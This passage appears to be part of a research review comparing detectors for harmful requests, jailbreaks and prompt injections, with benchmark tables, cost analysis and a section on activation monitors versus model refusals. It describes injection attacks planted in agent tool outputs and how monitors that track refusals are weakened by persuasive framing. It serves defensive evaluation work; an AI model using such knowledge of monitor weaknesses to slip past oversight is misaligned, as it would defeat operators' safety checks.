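Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested how much a word-count classifier depends on vocabulary that training and test prompts share. Their word-count classifier is TF-IDF with logistic regression. Their neural detector is a probe that they trained on the language model Qwen2.5-7B and transferred to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B by fitting a linear map between the two models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts.

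They used two harder versions of each test. One leaves out every test prompt that contains any of the 50 words most useful to the word-count classifier. The other balances the two classes and gives them similar vocabulary. These are the AUCs for the three tasks closest to harmful requests:

| Task | Detector | Standard test | Keywords held out | Matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Word counts | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
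| Toxicity | Transferred probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Content moderation | Word counts | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| Content moderation | Transferred probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Jailbreaks | Word counts | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaks | Transferred probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |

Without the keywords, word counts lose 15 points on toxicity, while the probe loses none. On moderation, word counts fall from slightly ahead of the probe to behind it, although the probe's score of 0.907 has a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.

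Jailbreaks don't follow the pattern. Every jailbreak in the test contained at least one of the 50 words, so none remained when Lee and Kondor held those words out. With matched vocabulary, the word-count classifier's score fell by 15 points and the neural probe's by 16, and the word-count classifier kept its lead. That lead is uncertain because the probe's interval runs from 0.71 to 0.85, but there is no sign that the probe handled the change of vocabulary better on this task.

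The keyword test is also biased against word counts, because Lee and Kondor chose the 50 words from the word-count classifier's own weights. Removing the prompts that this classifier handles most easily was bound to hurt it more than the probe. A neutral test would use a list of words written without looking at either detector, and would remove those words from the training data but keep them in the test.

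Lee and Kondor add that the transferred probe needs no labels, whereas word counts score only 0.668 on toxicity when trained on 25 labelled prompts and 0.836 when trained on 500. This comparison is misleading because they needed labelled prompts to train the original probe, and the same labels could be used to train the word-count classifier. Trained on all of them, it would score 0.904.

### Rankings that change with the test

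Akinrele and Gowda also ran the detectors from the HarmBench comparison on two injection tests. The harder one has 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts written to contain typical attack words, such as "ignore". TF-IDF had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of any detector on this test, at 0.81.

DeBERTa's advantage over TF-IDF is doubtful when both have the same false alarm rate. With 5% false alarms, DeBERTa caught 60% of the injections and TF-IDF caught 54%. But DeBERTa's result had a standard deviation of 37 points over the three training samples, compared with 10 for TF-IDF, so three runs are too few to show which is better on average. An operator who can train only once might reasonably prefer TF-IDF because its results vary less.

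Adding the hand-written cues to TF-IDF lowered the AUC on this test from 0.923 to 0.778, and recall at 5% false alarms from 54% to 5%. The harmless prompts were written to contain such cues, so the detector ranked the attacks above them less often. The same cues had improved the AUC on HarmBench.

ProtectAI's detector, which Akinrele and Gowda ran through the LLM Guard toolkit, changed rank even more between the two injection tests. On Qualifire's set of 3,986 prompts, it caught more attacks than any other detector they compared, at false-alarm rates of both 1% and 5%. On the harder test, it caught about one of the 339 injections at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector's rank on one of these tests is poor evidence of its rank on the other, and presumably even weaker evidence of its rank on harmful requests.

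### A service where 1% of prompts are harmful

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. Its rules catch 14% of the harmful prompts and flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, which is roughly what Corll's figures imply if about half of that corpus consisted of attacks. The learned classifiers do as well as Akinrele and Gowda's did on HarmBench:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
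|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| TF-IDF at 1% false alarms | 11 | 99 | 10% |
| RoBERTa at 1% false alarms | 44 | 99 | 31% |
| RoBERTa at 5% false alarms | 58 | 495 | 10% |

The rules beat TF-IDF outright here, as they catch more with a tenth of the false alarms. Against RoBERTa, the choice depends on costs. Let a missed harmful prompt cost $m$ and a false alarm cost $c$, and let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are harmful, $r$ recall and $f$ the false alarm rate. RoBERTa is the better choice when

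$$\frac{m}{c} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,(f_{\text{RoBERTa}} - f_{\text{rules}})}{\pi\,(r_{\text{RoBERTa}} - r_{\text{rules}})}.$$

When 1% of prompts are harmful, the right-hand side is $99 \times 0.009 / 0.30 \approx 3$, so the rules are better only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. This could be true if the filter blocks paying customers automatically and the language model refuses most harmful requests. It would not be true for requests about nerve agents. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful, the break-even ratio would rise to about 30, so rules with few false alarms become more attractive as harmful prompts get rarer.

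The operator could also raise RoBERTa's threshold until it flags only 0.1% of harmless prompts. If it still catches more than 14 of the 100, the rules lose their advantage in accuracy. Akinrele and Gowda's test has too few harmless prompts to measure this. Prompt Guard 2's large lead over the rules in *PIDS-Bench* suggests that a good classifier could beat them even at that rate.

High precision in a small test can also be weak evidence of precision in real traffic. Shire and Kim's rules caught about 72 attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,848 harmless prompts, but their true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.16%. If 1% of traffic were attacks, the rules would then raise 16 false alarms for every 3 or 4 attacks caught, a precision of about 18%. DeBERTa's precision in the same study would be 43% at the same share of attacks, even though its F1 on the ordinary test was 0.988.

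### Rules ahead of a classifier

An operator can also use both, blocking whatever the rules match and sending the rest to the classifier. This combination produces every false alarm that either would produce alone, so it is worthwhile only if the rules catch harmful prompts that the classifier misses.

In the example, RoBERTa at a 1% false-positive rate catches 44 of the 100 harmful prompts. If those include all 14 that the rules catch, adding the rules catches no more harmful prompts and adds up to 10 false alarms. If the two detectors miss prompts independently, the rules add about 8, for a total of 52. If RoBERTa misses all 14 that the rules catch, the total is 58, with at most 109 false alarms. Lowering RoBERTa's threshold to the 5% setting would also catch 58, but with 495 false alarms.

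Neither Shire and Kim nor Corll reports how many attacks the rules caught that the classifiers missed. Akinrele and Gowda provide the closest evidence. They combined RoBERTa with a score from hand-written rules that detect signs such as fake system messages and attempts to override instructions. At a 1% false-alarm rate on HarmBench, recall was 45.6% with the rule score and 43.6% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between training samples. Those rules mostly target injections, so rules written for harmful requests might add more.

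Adding rules in front of a classifier is probably most useful when the operator already knows what the classifier misses. If a new jailbreak template starts circulating and the classifier lets it through, the operator can block the exact wording in minutes, without retraining. Putting precise rules first saves little computation. In the example, they would stop 24 of the 10,000 prompts, and the classifier would still have to process the rest.

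A broad keyword list can save computation if only the matching texts go to the classifier, as in EleutherAI's project on dangerous biology. The combined system can't catch anything that the list misses, so the list has to match nearly every harmful prompt. Rules with 14% recall would limit the whole system to 14% recall at most.

A fast classifier is often a better first stage. Corll's system runs the SVM on every request, which takes a median of 0.13 milliseconds. Prompt Guard 2 takes a median of 49 milliseconds and is an optional second stage for ambiguous cases. The 75 patterns come after both.

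*CT0* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with two neural stages, tested on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised prompts. The first stage takes 8 milliseconds and caught 88.9% of the harmful requests with 6.7% false alarms. Sending its uncertain cases to a slower judge raised both recall and false alarms. When the judge read every request itself, it caught 96.6% with 14.3% false alarms. Lowering the first stage's threshold achieved most of that gain without the judge, catching 95.5% with 16.2% false alarms, or four more harmless prompts flagged than when the judge read everything.

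## What makes a classifier generalise better?

Adding harmless training prompts that closely resemble harmful ones is the best-supported way to make a classifier generalise better. It removes many false alarms, but mostly those caused by the shortcuts the new prompts target, and it can lower recall. Written rules and general models used as judges have also raised scores, but some of those gains were on prompts that the rule writers or the models may have already seen.

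Fomin tried seven fixes, but all of them used only the prompts already in the collection, so they couldn't add the missing harmless uses of words like "explosive". Subtracting the influence of keywords from an already trained classifier removed real evidence along with the keyword shortcut.

### Minimal pairs and a running count of words

A minimal pair is a harmful prompt and a harmless one that share most of their words. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) had Claude write 522,671 such pairs, mostly from requests in 31 public collections. Claude rewrote each request the way a real person might type it, then wrote a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a question about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless version is the same question about stage money.

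Pairs like this can still contain a shortcut if the writer keeps making the same change. If Claude often made a request harmless by adding that the user owns the thing in question, "own" would become a sign of a harmless prompt. Wu and Wei therefore ran a program that counted how many pairs had each word only in the harmful prompt and how many had it only in the harmless one. Once the difference between the two counts reached 30, the program listed the word so that later pairs would use it on the side where it was rarer. A word that is equally common on both sides has a ratio of 1 in the naive Bayes formula, so it doesn't affect the verdict.

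The count reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. By the end, the harmful side had "never" in 13,896 more pairs than the harmless side did, and the harmless side had "own" in 14,815 more. An editing pass cut these differences to 7,377 and 5,988, or 1.4% and 1.1% of all pairs.

Wu and Wei also rejected any pair whose harmful prompt contained a word such as "fake" or "hack", or whose harmless prompt contained an evasion phrase such as "quietly". In the final data, "hack" should therefore occur only in harmless prompts and "quietly" only in harmful ones. An automatic check flagged the labels in 5.26% of the pairs as possibly wrong, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, but Wu and Wei kept all of those pairs.

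### How performance grows with more labels

Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labelled examples, using 20 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured error as 1 minus the AUC, so guessing has an error of 0.5. On all six of their tasks, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections, the error fell with more labels until it reached a floor, and larger models had lower floors. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe trained on $D$ labels, they fitted

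$$E(N,D) = E_N + (0.5 - E_N)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E_N = A N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $E_N$ is the floor, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $B$ depend on the task and the model family. Wu and Wei worked out the formula on telling true factual statements from false ones, a task unrelated to harm. For the Qwen2.5 models, this gave $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3{,}400$. With these values, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model has an AUC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000. Labels beyond that add almost nothing, so further improvement needs a larger model or a different kind of probe.

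These figures are for a probe that reads every token at every layer. A simpler probe that reads only the last token at one layer did better when labels were scarce. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the more complex probe overtook it at about 9,100 labels.

The true-or-false test separates templates fairly strictly, because each type of fact has its own sentence template and Wu and Wei kept each type on one side of the split. For harmful requests, they kept only the two prompts of each pair together. Claude wrote nearly three pairs per original request on average, so a test prompt can share its original request, its entities and much of its wording with training prompts. This overlap should inflate scores less than it usually would, because most of the shared words occur in both prompts of a pair, which have opposite labels.

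Wu and Wei wanted to predict how well a probe will do, so they scored each probe on pairs made the same way as its training pairs. The results therefore don't show whether minimal pairs help with requests from real users. The language models' training data may have included the original public requests, though probably not Claude's rewrites. A classifier trained on these pairs also can't be fairly tested on AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench, because some of the requests Claude rewrote came from those benchmarks.

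### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Research on prompt injection provides better evidence about performance on new data. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kaan Kale and Sriram Vishwanath trained probes on six language models working as agents in AgentDojo's simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Each attack uses one of six templates to place the attacker's request in a file or message.

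Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A clean twin is the same moment in the conversation without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting, a block of text signed with the user's name, but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice, for example that a meeting has moved. They also added attacks without the formatting, so that formatting alone would not determine the label. These are the median percentages flagged at a threshold of 0.5, using the same type of classifier before and after the change:

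| Text tested | Seen applications, before | Seen applications, after | New applications, before | New applications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59 | 17 | 39 | 6 |
| Look-alikes, same template as in training | 95 | 11 | 81 | 10 |
| Look-alikes, other templates | 92 | 49 | 69 | 21 |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader | 81 | 33 | 58 | 15 |
| Attacks without formatting | 97 | 96 | 89 | 58 |

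All the look-alikes in the training data used one template. Those in the third row use two other templates, which appeared in the training data only in attacks. In the seen applications, the probes still flagged about half of the third-row look-alikes, compared with 11% of those in the training template. Kale and Vishwanath suggest adding look-alikes in every template, which is sensible but would only cover the templates a developer already knows.

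In new applications, the retrained probes caught 58% of the unformatted attacks, down from 89% (last row). Their scores were lower overall there, which also explains some of the drop in false alarms. Their ranking still improved slightly, with the AUC for real attacks against look-alikes in other templates rising from 0.81 to 0.85. In seen applications, it rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

Each addition mainly fixed the shortcut it targeted. In seen applications, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on clean twins from 57% to 22%, but the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probes still flagged 37% of clean twins. When Kale and Vishwanath instead added the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation, the probes still flagged 45% of clean twins. Extra harmless data helped much more when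 it matched the attacks. For the seen applications, Kale and Vishwanath needed only a few hundred clean twins and a few hundred look-alikes, alongside at least 17,000 existing examples.

The same data helped a TF-IDF model that read only the latest tool output. In the training applications, its false alarms on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%, though its recall on unformatted attacks also fell, from 92% to 85%. But its threshold didn't transfer to new applications. When Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, TF-IDF caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, while the probe caught 82%. With thresholds set on the new application's own normal traffic, TF-IDF caught 87% and the probe 74%. An operator who can collect normal traffic before switching on the filter may therefore not need a probe.

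The new applications share no tools, data or user tasks with the training applications, but they use the same attack templates. Even entities such as the attacker's bank account recur in the seen applications. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so the language models may have been trained on it.

### Training data written from rules

Another approach is to give a learned model the knowledge that a rule-based filter would contain. *Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on social media posts, not requests to a language model. Its 6,000 test items cover gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud, illicit advertising and harmless text. While checking the harmful posts, professional annotators wrote rules for recognising each category.

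GPT-4o then wrote 3,000 training examples per category, either with the rules or without them, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on each version. These are the F1 scores averaged over the six categories:

| Fine-tuned model | Training data written without rules | Training data written with rules |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (Chinese text encoder) | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
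| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 0.57 | 0.77 |

In both columns, the fine-tuned models also received the rules in their prompts, so the gains of 12 to 20 points come from better training examples. Without fine-tuning, adding the rules to the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.41 to 0.46, and raised that of the much more capable GPT-4o from 0.71 to 0.78. A small model seems to need examples of what the rules mean in practice.

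The gain was largest in the categories where the model had scored lowest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.82 on gambling and from 0.38 to 0.75 on fraud, but only from 0.72 to 0.75 on abuse. GPT-4o may have lacked good information about how gambling promoters on this platform write until the rules provided it.

However, this isn't a fair test of the rules. The annotators reviewed 2,000 candidate posts per category, and whenever a genuine violation matched no rule, they added or changed one. Liu and colleagues then drew the test posts from those candidates, so every harmful test post matched a rule. They also didn't exclude shared entities or templates. A fair test would use posts that appeared after the annotators had finished the rules.

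The harmful posts came from a platform's internal records, so the general models are unlikely to have seen them with these labels. The harmless text came from a public Chinese version of Alpaca, which those models may well have seen. This text also differs in style from social media posts, so a classifier could recognise it by style without judging its content.

### A general model as judge

General models are trained on far more text than any safety dataset contains, so they may recognise a harmful request whose entity and template are both missing from such datasets. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called BELLS. The paper compared five products sold or released as safeguards with six general models asked to classify prompts as harmful or benign. According to the accompanying post of the same name, the tests ran in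 January and February 2025, so all the models are now old.

The BELLS score gives 25% weight to recall on direct requests, 25% to recall on jailbreaks and 50% to the share of harmless prompts let through. A program that flags nothing therefore scores 0.5. The paper's summary table appears to have its two recall columns swapped, because they contradict its breakdown by type of harm. This table corrects the order:

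| System | Direct requests caught (%) | Jailbreaks caught (%) | False alarm rate (%) | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 7.2 | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6 | 89.6 | 6.2 | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7 | 82.7 | 11.5 | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4 | 60.5 | 0.7 | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2 | 79.5 | 18.9 | 0.820 |
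| Lakera Guard | 66.5 | 77.8 | 10.1 | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6 | 54.9 | 6.3 | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9 | 54.5 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

GPT-4 beat NeMo and Lakera Guard on all three measures, so its lead over them doesn't depend on how the measures are weighted. The gap between Mistral Large and NeMo is well within the margin of error. NeMo is also an awkward example of a specialised detector, because it works by giving GPT-3.5 an elaborate prompt.

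LLM Guard and Prompt Guard target attacks on a model's instructions, not direct requests, and their recall on jailbreaks may come largely from recognising templates. According to the post, some products flagged every question inside a jailbreak template, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe. The BELLS score leaves out harmless requests inside jailbreaks, so it doesn't penalise these false positives.

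BELLS can't exclude entities or templates that the general models have seen, because those models' training data are not public. Many of its direct prompts and jailbreak templates come from public collections, so the models may have seen them. GPT-4 also helped to label the prompts, although people reviewed the harmful ones and Mariaccia and colleagues kept a separate set for evaluating GPT-4. A commenter on the post said the harmless prompts looked too easy to show whether the general models flag too much.

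General models had lost their advantage on direct requests by June 2026. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main open guards. On content moderation, which covers direct requests and replies, the best specialised detectors and the best general models caught 93% to 96% of harmful items, with similarly low false alarm rates. The specialised detectors were about five times as fast. General models still had higher median recall on three of the four jailbreak datasets, and a lower median false alarm rate. On prompt injection, two dedicated detectors did best.

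About 40% of the harmful requests in *BELLS-O* come from public datasets such as HarmBench, which both kinds of system may have seen. Waibl and colleagues wrote about 30% by hand. These are better evidence of generalisation because no model can have trained on them, though they can still share entities or phrasings with older prompts. Waibl and colleagues generated the rest with an uncensored language model and had them paraphrased to remove signs of the generator. The harmless prompts are unambiguous by design, so they don't test whether a judge would flag a toxicologist's questions.

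For an operator, cost may matter more than a few points of recall. On jailbreaks, closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much as specialised detectors. The same commenter pointed out about the original BELLS that using a model to check its own inputs roughly doubles a service's computing cost.

### Monitors compared with the model's own refusals

A general model's decision to refuse or answer a prompt can conflict with its verdict when it is asked to judge whether the prompt is harmful. In the BELLS tests, the two conflicted on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large. If models recognise harm in requests that they answer anyway, a monitor that reads their activations might catch those requests.

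Mishra and colleagues tested this with the reworded requests and matched false alarm rates described earlier, where the 15 models refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard, which reads the activations at the end of the user's request, caught 23% in its published form with 200 training prompts. It did worse than refusal in 13 of the 15 models and clearly better in none.

Latent Guard's recall rose to 44% when it used the activations from just before the reply begins, and was clearly above the refusal rate in 12 models. However, the activations may already contain the model's decision to refuse by then, so the monitor could be detecting that decision rather than an independent judgment of harm.

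To find out, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC with which the monitor on model A predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for model B. Their measure is

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If the two monitors agree on the score for every prompt, $\Pi$ is 0. For example, if their shared scores predict A's refusals with an AUC of 0.7, they predict B's with 0.3, because B refuses exactly the prompts that A answers. A positive $\Pi$ means that each monitor's scores track its own model's decisions.

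Mishra and colleagues applied this to 38 monitors, each of which read the activations in a different way. Monitors with $\Pi$ of at most 0.18 caught at most 3 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, and none was reliably better. Monitors with $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 caught 4 to 10 points more than refusal. So the monitors that beat refusal were those that tracked the decision to refuse. Such a monitor is a poor backup for refusal, because a persuasive framing that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the monitor's score.

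Part of the gain also comes from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They searched each reply for standard refusal phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals without a listed phrase. The true refusal rate is therefore higher than 32%, and the monitors' advantage over that rate is smaller.

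The activations at the end of the request had one clear advantage, on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. On these, a linear probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of a sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same 4,000 prompts, and the difference was clear in all 15 models. With a few hundred training prompts, the activation monitors had no such lead overall.

The split kept related prompts together, but the same entity could appear on both sides. The harmful test prompts came from SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak, two public collections that some of the 15 models may have seen in training. If so, those models probably refused better than they would on new requests, and the monitors may have benefited too.
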